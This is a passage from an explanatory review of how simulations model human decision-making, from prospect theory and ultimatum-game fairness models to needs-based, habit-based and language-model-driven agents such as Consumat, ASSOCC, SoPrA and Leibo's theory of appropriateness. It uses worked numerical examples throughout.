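| Prospect theory, learned curves | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.15% |
| Unrestricted neural network | 84.81% |

Prospect theory's advantage over expected utility is less than one percentage point. It also gives small probabilities much less extra weight than earlier studies found, partly because the problems were more varied. Even the unrestricted network removes less than a fifth of expected utility's errors. For a modeller who needs a rough prediction of how a crowd will choose between ordinary gambles, other models are unlikely to do much better than expected utility with a well-fitted curve.

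Utility maximisation fares worse as an account of how people value gambles. The biggest improvement came from letting a gamble's value depend on the alternative offered with it. Expected utility and prospect theory both give a gamble the same value whatever the alternative, but people do not seem to.

The mixture of theories captures most of this effect with familiar parts. It has two utility curves, one of which gives losses extra weight, and two ways of weighting probabilities, one of which exaggerates small chances. It blends them according to the prizes and probabilities in both gambles. If one gamble is better in every outcome, the model instead predicts that a fixed share of people will choose it. The model still gives each gamble a number, but the numbers don't all come from a single utility function.

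Theories designed by people predicted choices better than the machine-learned ones when there was only as much data as earlier experiments had collected. A modeller with a few hundred observations may therefore do better with prospect theory than with a model that needs thousands to be more accurate.

### Offers in the ultimatum game

The ultimatum game, which Werner Güth and colleagues introduced in 1982, shows more than gambles do about how people treat each other. A proposer suggests how to split a sum of money with a responder. They receive their shares only if the responder accepts, and otherwise both get nothing. If both players want only money, the responder should accept any positive offer, and a proposer who expects this should offer as little as possible.

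People playing the ultimatum game do not simply maximise their own money. *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms* (Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues, 2020) uses a dataset of 5,950 demands and replies from six studies. In the first round, proposers tried to keep 56% of the money on average, and responders accepted 81% of the proposals. Some people refuse offers as high as 40%.

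Behaviour also varies between societies. In 2001 Joseph Henrich and colleagues reported that average offers ranged from 26% to 58% of the sum across 15 small-scale societies. Among the Machiguenga of Peru, offers were low and responders hardly ever refused them. Some Au and Gnau responders in Papua New Guinea refused offers of more than half. The researchers connected this to local customs of gift-giving, in which accepting a large gift creates an obligation to repay it.

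Economists have responded by adding other people's payoffs to the utility function. The best-known version comes from Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt (1999). For two players, it is:

U_i = x_i − α × max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β × max(x_i − x_j, 0)

Here x_i is the player's own money and x_j is the other player's. The weight α measures how much the player dislikes being behind, and β how much they dislike being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, less than 1 and no greater than α.

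Suppose a proposer offers €2 out of €10 to a responder with an α of 0.5. If the responder accepts, they end up €6 behind the proposer, and their utility is 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1. If they refuse, both players get nothing and the responder's utility is 0, so the responder refuses, giving up €2. The same responder would accept any offer above €2.50.

A proposer who knows this, and has a β of 0.3, will offer just over €2.50. That gives the proposer a utility of about 7.5 − 0.3 × 5 = 6, compared with 5 for an even split and 0 for an offer that the responder refuses. If the responder could not refuse, the same proposer would offer nothing, because giving away a euro lowers utility by 1 and narrowing the gap by €2 raises it by only 0.6. The same pair of weights can therefore predict generous or selfish behaviour, depending on whether the responder can refuse.

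### When an extra term explains something

Fehr and Schmidt's formula is useful because evidence can contradict it. Since β is less than 1, the formula predicts that a responder will accept every offer of half or more. The Au and Gnau refusals of such offers contradict that prediction for any permitted weights.

Experimenters can also measure the weights in one game and use them to predict choices in another. Mariana Blanco, Dirk Engelmann and Hans-Theo Normann did this in 2011 by having the same people play four games. The formula predicted the group's overall behaviour with some success, but it did less well for individuals. That may be good enough for a modeller who wants a realistic average, but in a simulation where the same agents meet repeatedly in different situations, it could make each agent's behaviour unrealistic from one situation to the next.

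The formula also leaves out intentions. In a 2003 experiment by Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher, proposers chose between two ways to split ten points, one of which was always to keep eight and offer two. 44% of responders refused the offer of two when the alternative was an even split, but only 9% refused it when the alternative was for the proposer to keep all ten. The payoffs from accepting and refusing were the same in both cases, so no utility function that depends only on payoffs can explain the difference.

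A researcher could add a term to the utility function for unkind intentions and another for the burden of a large gift. Each might describe something real, but Hodgson's objection about unfalsifiable theories applies unless the term is determined by evidence other than the refusals. For example, the researcher could ask people beforehand how strongly they feel obliged to repay gifts, then use the answers to predict who will refuse a generous offer.

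Models based on norms have the same problem. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues simulate proposers whose demand is a weighted average of two values. One is the demand that maximises a utility reflecting how the agent weighs wealth against fairness. The other comes from a norm that the agent infers from replies, and is halfway between the lowest demand it has seen someone refuse and the highest it has seen someone accept.

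With the best-fitting settings, simulated proposers demanded 558 out of 1,000 in the first round, close to the human average of 562. But as they learned, their demands rose too far, reaching 647 by the tenth round, compared with 584 for people.

Even a perfect fit would not reveal what drives an individual. Suppose the norm is 600. An agent whose values favour a demand of 500, and who gives values and norms equal weight, demands 550. So does an agent whose values favour 525 and who gives them two-thirds of the weight. If a responder refuses 550, and 550 is also the highest demand that either agent has seen someone accept, the norm falls to 550. The first agent then demands 525 and the second 533. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tell such agents apart with a program that chooses its replies so that the agents' next demands will differ. Ordinary experiments rarely do this, so their results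 often fit several explanations.

### Models trained on many experiments

Researchers who only need predictions can try to avoid choosing a theory of motivation. In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues released Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on over ten million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. The training data describe each experiment in words, and the model learns to predict each participant's next response. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than established psychological models did in nearly every experiment. It could also predict choices after some changes to the tasks, such as a new cover story.

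Critics doubt that Centaur has learned how people think. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for several tasks with an order to always answer "J". Anyone who understood the order would have answered "J" every time, but Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices, often better than the specialised psychological models did. It seems to rely partly on patterns in the answers that have little to do with the task.

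When Centaur predicts a participant's next choice, it is given that participant's real earlier choices. When Sabrina Namazova and colleagues let it play through whole experiments by itself, its behaviour differed systematically from people's. An agent in a simulation has to act on its own earlier choices, so a model that predicts the next response well may still simulate people badly.

Predicting the most common choice is not enough either. Suppose 60 out of 100 people offer half of the money and 40 offer less. A model that always offers half will match the majority, but a society simulated with it will contain no one who offers less. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested a new class of AI systems that may reproduce this variation better. A decision model reads a description of a situation and a list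 of options, and returns a probability for each option, so a simulation can draw different choices for different agents.

Saxena and colleagues compared ten decision models with eight language models, which some researchers now use in place of human participants. In five economic games, including the ultimatum game, the four leading decision models matched the spread of human choices better than the language models did in 79 of 80 comparisons. The language models were better at picking the most common answers.

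They also used data from a field experiment in which applicants to a call centre chose between two jobs with different wages and working arrangements. As the wage gap changed, the share of applicants choosing each job shifted gradually. The leading decision models reproduced this shift, whereas language models tended to switch abruptly from one job to the other.

An estimated 25–30% of the applicants had not paid attention and chose at random, so the researchers removed this effect before making the comparison. Nearly all the models showed little or no inattention, so a simulation that used them unaltered would leave out a sizeable part of how people behaved. The models were also trained after the human results were published, so some of the answers may have been in the training data.

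A close match to the spread of people's choices is little evidence about their motives. If a decision model predicts a 40% chance that someone will refuse an offer of €2, the refusals could come from envy, anger at the proposer or a local norm. To predict what would happen if the norm changed, a modeller still needs a theory that distinguishes these explanations.

### Choices that nobody lists

Laboratory experiments can test precise conditions such as independence because the experimenter controls the options, prizes and probabilities. Kahneman and Tversky pointed out that field studies allow only crude tests, since researchers cannot measure probabilities and utilities well enough outside the laboratory. But people making everyday decisions rarely have a written list of options and odds.

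People choose differently when they have to learn the odds for themselves. In a 2004 study by Ralph Hertwig and colleagues, one group read a description of two options: a gamble with an 80% chance of 4 points and otherwise nothing, or a sure 3 points. Only 36% chose the gamble. Another group learned about the same options by pressing buttons and seeing sample outcomes, and 88% of them chose the gamble. Some of the difference arose because people took few samples and so saw the zero outcome less often than its true probability. People also learn about shops, routes and neighbours from experience, so decision weights estimated from written gambles may not suit a simulated commuter who has learned which trains run late.

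After a few months, the commuter may not compare trains at all. An experiment that asks them to choose between two trains makes them consider both, which interrupts the routine it would need to observe. Its results can show which train they would pick after thinking about it, but not how often they think about it.

A laboratory session is also too short for people to take up a career, change their diet or come to want different things. The ultimatum data come from anonymous players who meet a new partner in each of 20 rounds, so they can't build reputations or agree on rules. Experiments in which groups share irrigation water let people do more of both, but a village may take years to settle who cleans the canal and what happens to those who don't.

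## Simulated people who settle for enough or balance several needs

*Consumats in a commons dilemma* (Jager, Janssen and Vlek, 1999) uses simulation to study how people manage a shared resource, such as a fish stock, over long periods. Its agents do not always maximise utility, because people often act out of habit or copy each other. The model combines two older ideas, that people stop searching when an option is good enough and that they divide their efforts among several needs.

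### Stopping at good enough

In the 1950s Herbert Simon proposed that people accept the first option that reaches a set level, their aspiration level. He called this satisficing. To build a satisficing agent, a modeller has to specify its aspiration level, the order in which it considers options, and how success or failure changes the level.

Suppose someone looking for a flat scores each one out of 100. They start with an aspiration level of 80 and lower it by 5 after each rejection. The first three flats score 62, 55 and 71. The searcher rejects the first two, which lowers the level to 70, and takes the third. The fourth flat would have scored 90, and the searcher would have taken it if they had seen it first. After an easy search, a satisficer raises the level for next time.

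Economists can object that this is maximisation with a cost of searching. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and each viewing costs 2 points. If the seeker can already take a flat that scores t, one more viewing would improve on it by an average of (100 − t)²/200 points. This gain equals the 2-point cost when t is 80, so a maximiser also accepts the first flat that scores at least 80.

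The two seekers still differ in what they need to know and how they respond to change. Only the maximiser has to know how the scores are spread. If the cost of a viewing rises to 8 points, the maximiser drops the threshold to 60 at once, whereas the satisficer lowers it only after some disappointing flats. David, Sichman and Coelho (2001), in *Agent-Based Social Simulation with Coalitions in Social Reasoning*, write that people must often decide on options one at a time, as they come, even when information is easy to get.

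Some rules save effort by ignoring information. Take-the-best, which Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein described in 1996, compares two options on one cue at a time and stops at the first cue that separates them. They used it for judgements such as which of two German cities is larger, starting with the most reliable cue. Someone choosing between two flats could start with the most important feature instead, checking for a quiet street, then a nearby station, then a balcony. If only flat A is on a quiet street, they pick it without comparing the other features.

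A weighted sum can reproduce these choices. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, flat A scores 4 and flat B scores 3. The sum agrees with take-the-best for every pair of flats because each weight is larger than all the later ones combined. Observers therefore can't tell the two rules apart from the choices alone, but they can by recording which features people look up.

### Habit, imitation and search

In 1956, Simon also described a simple organism that stores food and looks for more before its store runs out. If it has several needs, it can attend to each in time without working out how much food is worth how much water. Jager and colleagues' Consumat model combines this idea with theories of habit and imitation. Its agents harvest a shared resource, and each decides how many hours to work, up to 16. Work provides food, and the remaining time satisfies a need for leisure.

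Satisfaction with food is 1 − e^(−αC), where C is the amount harvested and α sets how quickly satisfaction rises with the harvest. Each extra unit adds less than the one before. In the simulations, a harvest of 0.25 units gives a satisfaction of 0.71, and 0.56 units gives 0.94. Satisfaction with leisure is calculated the same way. The model raises each satisfaction to a power that reflects its importance and multiplies the results, so an agent with no food has an overall satisfaction of zero however much leisure it has.

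At each step, an agent goes through the following procedure:

1. It compares its satisfaction with a minimum level.
2. It calculates its uncertainty, which is the gap between the harvest it expected and the one it got, and compares this with a tolerance level.
3. It uses the two results to select one of four ways of choosing.
4. It works the chosen number of hours, and the harvest changes both its satisfaction and the resource.

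| | Low uncertainty | High uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| **Satisfied** | Repetition: do the same as last time | Imitation: do what a similar agent did last time |
| **Dissatisfied** | Optimisation: compare all the options and take the best | Inquiry: compare its own behaviour with a similar agent's and take the better |

The 1999 version calls optimisation "deliberation" and inquiry "social comparison". An optimising agent calculates how each possible number of working hours would affect its satisfaction over a set number of future steps. Agents using the other three processes consider at most two options.

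Jager and colleagues began with one agent and a resource of 2.5 units that grew by 10% per step. When the agent always optimised but looked only one step ahead, it worked nine hours a day and had almost exhausted the resource by step 8. When it looked 20 steps ahead, it soon cut its work to about four hours and kept the resource at a high level. They then gave the far-sighted agent a minimum satisfaction of 0.75. Eight hours of work was enough to satisfy it, so it repeated that choice without checking the resource and exhausted it by step 7.

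In another experiment, where the harvest per hour fell as the resource shrank, habit left an agent more satisfied in the long run. An agent that was very easy to satisfy kept working its eight hours out of habit. An agent that was harder to satisfy and looked only one step ahead worked more as its harvests shrank, which depleted the resource further. Optimising therefore helped an agent only if it looked far enough ahead.

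Imitation made overharvesting spread. In one run, an agent that could harvest only 60% as much per hour as its neighbour became dissatisfied first and worked longer. This made harvests less predictable, so the more productive agent, though satisfied, became uncertain and copied the longer hours. Both ended up working 12 hours. When Jager and colleagues turned imitation off, the more productive agent stayed at eight hours and the resource lasted better. They found the same effect with 25 agents.

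In the model, greater uncertainty led to larger harvests, as it had in earlier experiments with real people. This match supports the model's overall behaviour but not its explanation, since people might take more because they copy others, as the agents do, or because they hope the resource is larger than it looks.

Jager and colleagues also describe a seemingly stricter test of a different model. In 1998 Andreas Ernst built agents with three motives: their own gain, a healthy resource and equal outcomes. People who played a fishing game with these agents could not tell that they were simulated. But as with the simulated proposers in the ultimatum game, such a match is weak evidence about people's motives.

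Around 2019 Jager, Patrycja Antosz and others developed a successor called HUMAT to study how residents come to support or oppose local energy and transport projects. Its agents have practical needs, such as comfort, as well as social needs and values. They rate how far each option satisfies or frustrates each need, and an option that satisfies some needs but frustrates others creates dissonance. An agent whose dissonance exceeds its tolerance talks to others before it chooses. It tries to persuade its friends if its preferred option would put it at odds with them, and asks others for information if the conflict is between comfort and values.

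Suppose a resident rates a car-free street +0.8 for comfort and −0.8 for fitting in with the neighbours, and both needs matter equally. A weighted sum gives 0, the same as for a resident who doesn't care about the street. In HUMAT, only the first resident starts to lobby the neighbours. Agents still tend to choose the option with the highest overall satisfaction, but conflicts between their needs determine who talks to whom, and these conversations can change the ratings.

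### Needs that run down

The agents in ASSOCC, a simulation of the COVID-19 pandemic, have a much larger set of needs. The computer scientist Frank Dignum and 13 colleagues started building the simulation in March 2020, as volunteers, to help governments see how health measures would affect social life and the economy as well as infections. The full version simulates a town of about 1,100 agents, with homes, schools, workplaces, shops and places to meet. Each day has four steps, and at each step an agent chooses what to do and where.

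In *Analysing the combined health, social and economic impacts of the corovanvirus pandemic*, Dignum, Davidsson and colleagues (2020) started from psychological theories of values, such as security and concern for others, and of motives, such as wanting company and avoiding unfamiliar situations. The model would have run too slowly if the simulated people had reasoned about all of these, so the team translated the most relevant ones into needs that become less satisfied over time. The motive for company, for example, became a need for belonging.

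The later version that Dignum describes in the 2021 book *Social Simulation for a Crisis* has 12 needs. Satisfaction of eight of them falls over time unless the agent attends to them. Sleep keeps 80% of its level at each step and belonging keeps 99%, so after a day of four steps without attention they are at 41% and 96% of their starting levels. The other four depend on the agent's circumstances. Satisfaction of the food need, for instance, is the amount of food at home divided by two weeks' supply. Following rules and conforming to friends are also needs, so a lonely enough agent can break a lockdown.

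The agent lists the activities that are possible at that time, usually two to five, and gives each a score:

score(a) = Σ w_n × g_n(a) × (1 − s_n)

Here w_n is the importance of need n, g_n(a) is what activity a could contribute to it, and s_n is how satisfied it already is, from 0 to 1. The last factor keeps one need from determining every choice. If belonging is at 0.9, only a tenth of what seeing friends could contribute to it counts, so activities that serve less important needs can score higher. The sum also favours activities that serve several needs at once. Going to work earns money, complies with the rules and provides company, so agents seldom skip it.

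Dignum and colleagues first used a version with about 330 agents to test whether closing schools would slow the virus. Over 40 runs, infections peaked at 210 to 215 agents whether or not the schools closed. Agents who had spent the week at home with their children lacked company, so they went shopping at the weekend and met people from outside their usual groups. They conclude that closing schools increased the spread, but they also report that the differences were not significant, so their results support only the weaker claim that closing schools did not help. About 80 agents, nearly a quarter of the town, died in each case, so the simulated disease was far deadlier than the real one.

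The team later tested an app that warns people who have been near someone infected. They ran the full model 50 times for each level of use and assumed that the app never missed a contact and that tests were instant and always right. If 80% of phone owners used it, the peak of infections fell by about a quarter, but the share of the town infected over the whole run fell only from 84% to 79%. One reason is that the app often warned people who lived with the infected person and could hardly avoid them anyway.

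Epidemiologists at Oxford had predicted a much larger benefit, with the app cutting total infections in their model from about 62% of the population to 23%. Dignum's team compared the two models and found curves of similar shape, with a first rise, a pause during lockdown and a second wave. But the team had taken its model of the disease from the Oxford one, so some similarity was built in. The comparison used no data from the real epidemic.

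The disagreement about the app does not test the needs model either. ASSOCC's agents averaged about 55 contacts a day in ordinary times, and even in lockdown they had about as many as Oxford's agents normally did. This difference alone could make the virus much harder to stop. Some of ASSOCC's agents also broke quarantine because of their needs. To find out how much the needs contributed, a modeller would have to keep the contacts and the disease the same and change only the decision rule.

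Dignum and colleagues say that ASSOCC deliberately avoids detailed predictions and is meant to show decision makers how the consequences of a policy are connected. The weekend shopping is a good example, because officials can check whether it happens and plan for it. But a government deciding whether to pay for an app also needs to know whether the app will prevent 5% of infections or more than half.

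### An agent that needs food and company

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of depletion. At each step, an agent can either cook, which can contribute 0.5 to its need for food, or visit friends, which can contribute 0.5 to its need for company. Food has a weight of 0.6 and company 0.4.

Under a fixed weighted sum, cooking scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and visiting scores 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. Nothing changes these scores, so the agent cooks at every step and never visits its friends.

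Now suppose the agent uses ASSOCC's formula. Both needs start at 0.5 and keep 80% of their level at each step. The chosen activity then adds its contribution, multiplied by how unsatisfied the need was. At the first step, food goes from 0.5 to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65, while company falls to 0.40.

| Step | Food | Company | Score for cooking | Score for visiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
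| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.150 | 0.100 | Cook |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.105 | 0.120 | Visit |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.144 | 0.076 | Cook |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.103 | 0.101 | Cook |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.091 | 0.121 | Visit |
| 6 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.133 | 0.076 | Cook |

The agent now cooks more often than it visits, in line with the weights, but it still attends to both needs. A disruption also affects its later behaviour. If a lockdown prevents visits for several steps, its level of company keeps falling, and the agent becomes increasingly inclined to visit once it can. The agent with fixed scores would behave the same before, during and after the lockdown.

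### Does a needs model still maximise?

Like a utility maximiser, the needs agent calculates a weighted sum and picks the option with the highest score. It also always makes the same choice as a maximiser whose utility is 0.6 times its food level plus 0.4 times its company level after the next step. At step 2, cooking would give this maximiser 0.6 × 0.695 + 0.4 × 0.32 = 0.545, and visiting would give it 0.6 × 0.52 + 0.4 × 0.62 = 0.560. It visits, as the needs agent does, and the gap of 0.015 is the same as in the table. The two agents always agree because the part of each need that carries over to the next step does not depend on the choice.

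Depletion therefore changes what the utility depends on but not the decision rule. Unlike the fixed agent, which scores activities in isolation, the needs agent scores them according to its current state, much as a reward can depend on an animal's hunger.

The needs agent does differ from a maximiser that plans ahead. At step 4 it chooses to cook, by a narrow margin. If it added up its weighted satisfaction over the next two steps, it would get 1.16 from cooking and then visiting, but 1.18 from visiting and then cooking. By looking only one step ahead, it serves its own needs slightly worse. ASSOCC's designers accepted this because it meant they didn't have to build a planning system, and people may not plan their evenings that precisely either.

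The pattern of ending with a sum is not limited to models of the pandemic. Berga (2026), in *Building Socio-Affective Artificial Intelligence for Interactive Multi-Agent Simulations*, presents AGIMUD, software for game worlds that people share with artificial agents. A language model suggests what an agent might do, such as hoarding resources or proposing peace, and a separate program scores the possible actions:

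U(a) = values + norms − belief conflict − ½ × cooperation term

The agent scores each possible action in four ways and takes the action with the highest total. The first score measures how well the action fits the agent's weights on ten basic values. The second rewards compliance with eight principles for managing shared resources and subtracts the expected cost of sanctions. The third is a penalty for conflicting beliefs when the agent notices signs of deception, and the fourth uses a measure of each agent's contribution to the group.

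AGIMUD therefore still maximises a utility, despite the social theory built into it. A high score for personal values can make up for a low score for norms. None of the four scores includes a need that runs down. As a result, an agent whose beliefs and surroundings stay the same keeps getting the same totals, which makes it more like the agent that always cooks than the one that remembers its friends.

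Satisficing and Consumat depart further from maximisation, because their agents compare options only in some circumstances. If a better fishing ground opens nearby, a maximiser that knows about it moves there at once, while a satisfied Consumat agent stays where it is until its harvest falls or its neighbour moves. An economist could attribute this to the effort of thinking, but would then have to explain why that effort disappears when the agent becomes dissatisfied.

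### What the extra detail costs

Each addition gives the modeller more numbers to set. In the example with food and company, the fixed sum has one free weight and two contributions. Depletion adds two decay rates and two starting levels. ASSOCC would have 12 weights even without depletion. Depletion adds eight decay rates, which take only three different values, and a starting level for each need. AGIMUD has no decay rates in its scores, but it still has 34 numbers to set. Ten are value weights, and the other 24 are a weight, a chance of detection and a severity of punishment for each of the eight principles.

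Consumat adds only three parameters to an agent that always optimises: a minimum satisfaction, an uncertainty tolerance and a limit on how much another agent can differ and still count as similar. If a modeller sets the first two to 1, the agent is never satisfied and never uncertain, so it optimises every time. This makes it easy to test what the added parameters contribute, and Jager and colleagues used that setting as their starting point.

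Exploring even a few parameters takes many simulation runs. Jager and colleagues tried ten values for each of the two thresholds and ran each combination ten times, for 1,000 runs. Varying the similarity limit and the planning horizon in the same way would have taken 100,000. The ASSOCC team adjusted the model's parameters until agents led plausible daily lives and met a realistic number of people. The agents' ordinary routines are therefore not evidence for the model, although their reactions to a new policy could be if someone compared them with what real people did.

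Wijermans and colleagues warn modellers against assuming that a satisficing rule or a few social influences will make agents realistic. They want the decision model to fit the decision, and accept that a self-interested maximiser may sometimes be the right choice. Fixed weights may be enough to model a household picking the cheapest electricity tariff, but a model of a household in its third month of lockdown has to represent what the household has gone without.

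## Simulated people who follow norms, habits and roles

A household in lockdown also has rules to obey and routines it can no longer keep. ASSOCC's agents weigh the rules against their other needs. Other modellers have built agents that can follow a plan, rule or habit without first weighing their options.

### Keeping to a plan

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents follow an account of planning that the philosopher Michael Bratman published in 1987. The agent's beliefs are what it takes to be true, its desires are the results it would like, and its intentions are the plans it has committed itself to. Adam and Gaudou, in *BDI agents in social simulations*, describe the basic cycle:

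1. The agent notices new events.
2. It updates its beliefs.
3. It drops any intention that it has already achieved or now believes to be impossible.
4. It searches its library of plans for those that would serve its goal in the present circumstances.
5. If it has no current plan, it selects one of these.
6. It carries out the next step of its plan, which may be an action or a smaller goal that needs a plan of its own.

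Suppose a commuter scores taking the bus at 6 and cycling in the rain at 5, and so goes to the bus stop. Then the rain stops, and the score for cycling rises to 7. An agent that maximises at every step walks home to get its bicycle. A BDI agent keeps waiting, because the bus can still get it to work, and looks for another plan only if it learns that the bus isn't coming.

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, specified the conditions under which an agent can drop a goal. Rao and Georgeff (1991) explain in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* that a "fanatically committed" agent keeps a goal until it believes that it has achieved the goal or never will. An agent with a weaker, "relativized" commitment also drops the goal if some other specified condition holds. For example, a commuter with this kind of commitment might go home on hearing that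 the office is closed today.

According to Adam and Gaudou, some BDI programs select the first plan that applies and others select the plan with the greatest expected utility. In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) set out to base these agents on decision theory as well as symbolic reasoning. A BDI agent can therefore maximise expected utility when it selects a plan, then commit to that plan and stop comparing alternatives until it succeeds or fails.

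Adam and Gaudou recommend BDI agents to social scientists mainly because the agents can explain their actions. If asked why it is standing in the street, the commuter can report a goal (getting to work) and a belief (the bus is coming). Experts on the people being simulated can then check whether the reasons are plausible. However, BDI agents take more work to build and more computing time to run. The match with everyday language is convenient, but it is weak evidence that people decide this way, because they also cite goals and beliefs to explain things they did without thinking.

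### Obeying and breaking rules

The basic BDI agent has no concept of an obligation. Normative agents add obligations, permissions and prohibitions. Mercuur (2021), in *Simulating Human Routines*, mentions two frameworks for such agents. EMIL-A models how norms emerge in a society, so its agents have to recognise a norm before they can adopt it. BOID, which Jan Broersen and colleagues introduced in 2001, models how agents use norms they already have.

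BOID stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, and an agent's character depends on which of these takes priority in a conflict. A "social" agent lets obligations override desires, while a "selfish" one does the reverse. Adam and Gaudou note that because agents can break rules, a modeller also has to decide what happens to those that do. In a 2007 simulation by Ron Sun and Isaac Naveh, for example, an institution could punish agents that refused to contribute food to a common store.

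Punishment makes it hard to tell a norm-follower from a maximiser. Suppose parking on the pavement saves a driver €5, and wardens catch one offender in five and fine them €40. The expected fine is €8, so a driver who cares only about money obeys, and so does a driver who puts obligations first. If the wardens catch only one in ten, the expected fine falls to €4, and only the driver who puts obligations first still obeys.

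A modeller could give the first driver a dislike of breaking rules worth €3. That driver would then obey at the lower rate of fines, since 5 − 4 − 3 is negative, but would still park on the pavement if the wardens stopped patrolling. A larger dislike would prevent that too, unless the saving were large enough to outweigh it. An agent that ranks obligations strictly above desires would obey however large the saving. No single utility can represent its preferences, which have the same form as those of the doctor who would not risk betraying a patient for any sum. Most real drivers would probably break the rule for a large enough saving, so the extra term is the better model for them.

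### Habits and shared meaning

In *Modelling Agents Endowed with Social Practices*, Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker (2018) designed an agent called SoPrA to simulate habits such as driving to work, which most drivers do without first consulting a rule or a plan. They drew on social practice theory, a branch of sociology that describes everyday life as a set of shared routines. The practice of driving to work links an activity to a setting (the house at eight in the morning), materials (a car) and a meaning (such as efficiency). SoPrA represents meaning by values, because researchers can measure values with surveys and have found similar ones in 82 countries.

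Mercuur and colleagues support treating habit separately by citing a review in which a questionnaire measure of habit had a correlation of 0.44 with behaviour, and a meta-study in which habit predicted car use better than attitudes, norms or values did. These results could reflect habits that bypass reasons, but they could also reflect stable reasons, since someone who is better off driving every day will do so, and soon without much thought.

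The version in Mercuur's thesis decides as follows:

1. For each activity, the agent adds up how strongly the things around it trigger that activity.
2. It compares each total with a threshold, which rises when the agent is paying more attention.
3. If exactly one activity is above the threshold, the agent does it.
4. If several are above the threshold, it chooses among them by its values. If none is, it chooses among all activities by its values.

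When the agent chooses by its values, it rates each activity by how much it cares about each value and how strongly it connects the activity with that value. It then picks an activity at random, with probability proportional to its rating. If the train is rated 5 and the car 1, the agent takes the train five times out of six, so even its deliberate choices don't always go to the highest-rated activity.

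Mercuur and colleagues describe Bob, who normally drives his children to school on his way to work. He has recently come to care about the environment, but he still drives on school mornings. One day the children are away, his partner Alice suggests the train, and he agrees. Suppose that seeing the car keys triggers driving with a strength of 0.4, having the children there adds another 0.4, and the threshold for acting on habit is 0.6. On a school morning the total is 0.8, so Bob drives. Without the children it is 0.4, so he consults his values. A maximiser might also take the train that day, since there is nobody to drop off, but it would have considered the environment every morning, while Bob, acting on habit, did not.

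Each time Bob drives, his driving habit strengthens by a fixed fraction of the distance to its maximum of 1. With a fraction of 0.1, a strength of 0.4 becomes 0.46. Psychologists disagree about what happens when he does something else in the same setting. In one theory the old habit weakens, in this example from 0.4 to 0.36, while in the other it persists and a new habit has to become stronger than it.

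Mercuur simulated 15 commuters under each theory and looked for the conditions under which the results differed most. The clearest case was a campaign that encouraged drivers to take either the train or a bicycle. Agents whose habits persisted mostly kept driving, because they split their new trips between the two alternatives and neither became a strong enough habit. Agents whose habits faded gave up the car. Mercuur suggests testing this prediction on people by encouraging one group to take the train and another to take the train or cycle. The difference may be smaller in reality, because Mercuur chose the settings that made it largest.

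SoPrA's agents also record what they think other people do and value. The model treats an agent's own regular behaviour as a habit, and what the agent believes everyone regularly does as a norm. Agents can use norms to coordinate. For example, an agent that cycles to work but believes most of its colleagues drive can ask one for a lift. *Integrating Social Practice Theory in Agent-Based Models* (Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker, 2020) reviewed 11 earlier designs, including BDI, BOID, EMIL-A and Consumat, and found none that fully represented habits, shared views or the links between activities. Its criteria came from social practice theory, so the review shows what the other designs leave out, but not whether the omissions make their predictions worse.

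### What a person like me does

SoPrA's modeller has to list every activity, trigger and value by hand, but a language model has already absorbed many of them from text. Joel Leibo and others at Google DeepMind have built a general theory of behaviour on this fact. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets et al., 2024) presents the theory, and *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets et al., 2026) develops it into a direct challenge to utility maximisation.

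The theory treats a person as an actor who plays that person. To simulate Alice, a language model predicts what Alice would do next, and the prediction becomes her action. Leibo and colleagues call this predictive pattern completion. It works in five steps:

1. An observation, expressed in words, enters the global workspace, which holds whatever the agent is attending to at the moment.
2. The agent uses the contents of the workspace to search its memory, and adds the memory that matches best.
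3. It can put further questions to the language model, such as how long it is until the next meal. Each answer joins the workspace and influences the answers that follow.
4. The language model answers the question of what Alice does next, and Alice does it.
5. The whole sequence goes into memory, where later searches can find it.

In symbols, the action a is drawn from a probability distribution:

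a ~ p( · | φ(o, z₁, …, z_K))

Here o is the observation, z₁ to z_K are the memories and answers added to it, φ turns all of this into a prompt, and p is the language model, which assigns a probability to every possible continuation. The agent requires only the probability of each action for someone like Alice, whereas a maximiser would require a number for how good each outcome is.

Leibo and colleagues illustrate the process with Alice looking at an apple and a banana. She remembers that she is hungry and likes apples, so the language model's likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, she will probably eat the banana. A memory that eating apples is forbidden would have a stronger effect, and would come up in many more situations than Bob's request. If she remembers that there will be a feast in an hour, she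 may eat nothing. If the banana were a plate, Alice wouldn't need a memory that plates are inedible, because the language model already contains that knowledge.

The agent can also decide by answering a series of questions. Leibo and colleagues compare two such series and take the second from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen, who named it the logic of appropriateness.

| Logic of consequences | Logic of appropriateness |
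|---|---|
| What are my options? | What kind of situation is this? |
| What would follow from each? | What kind of person am I? |
| Which has the highest expected value? | What does a person like me do in a situation like this? |

The same language model answers both sets of questions, and people learn from their culture which set to use when. On this view, calculating expected value is itself a norm. For example, a manager draws up a cost-benefit analysis because the board would disapprove of a decision without one. Leibo and colleagues go too far when they add that journals will reject an economist's paper if it violates the axioms of expected utility. Kahneman and Tversky published prospect theory, which violates them, in *Econometrica*, a leading economics journal.

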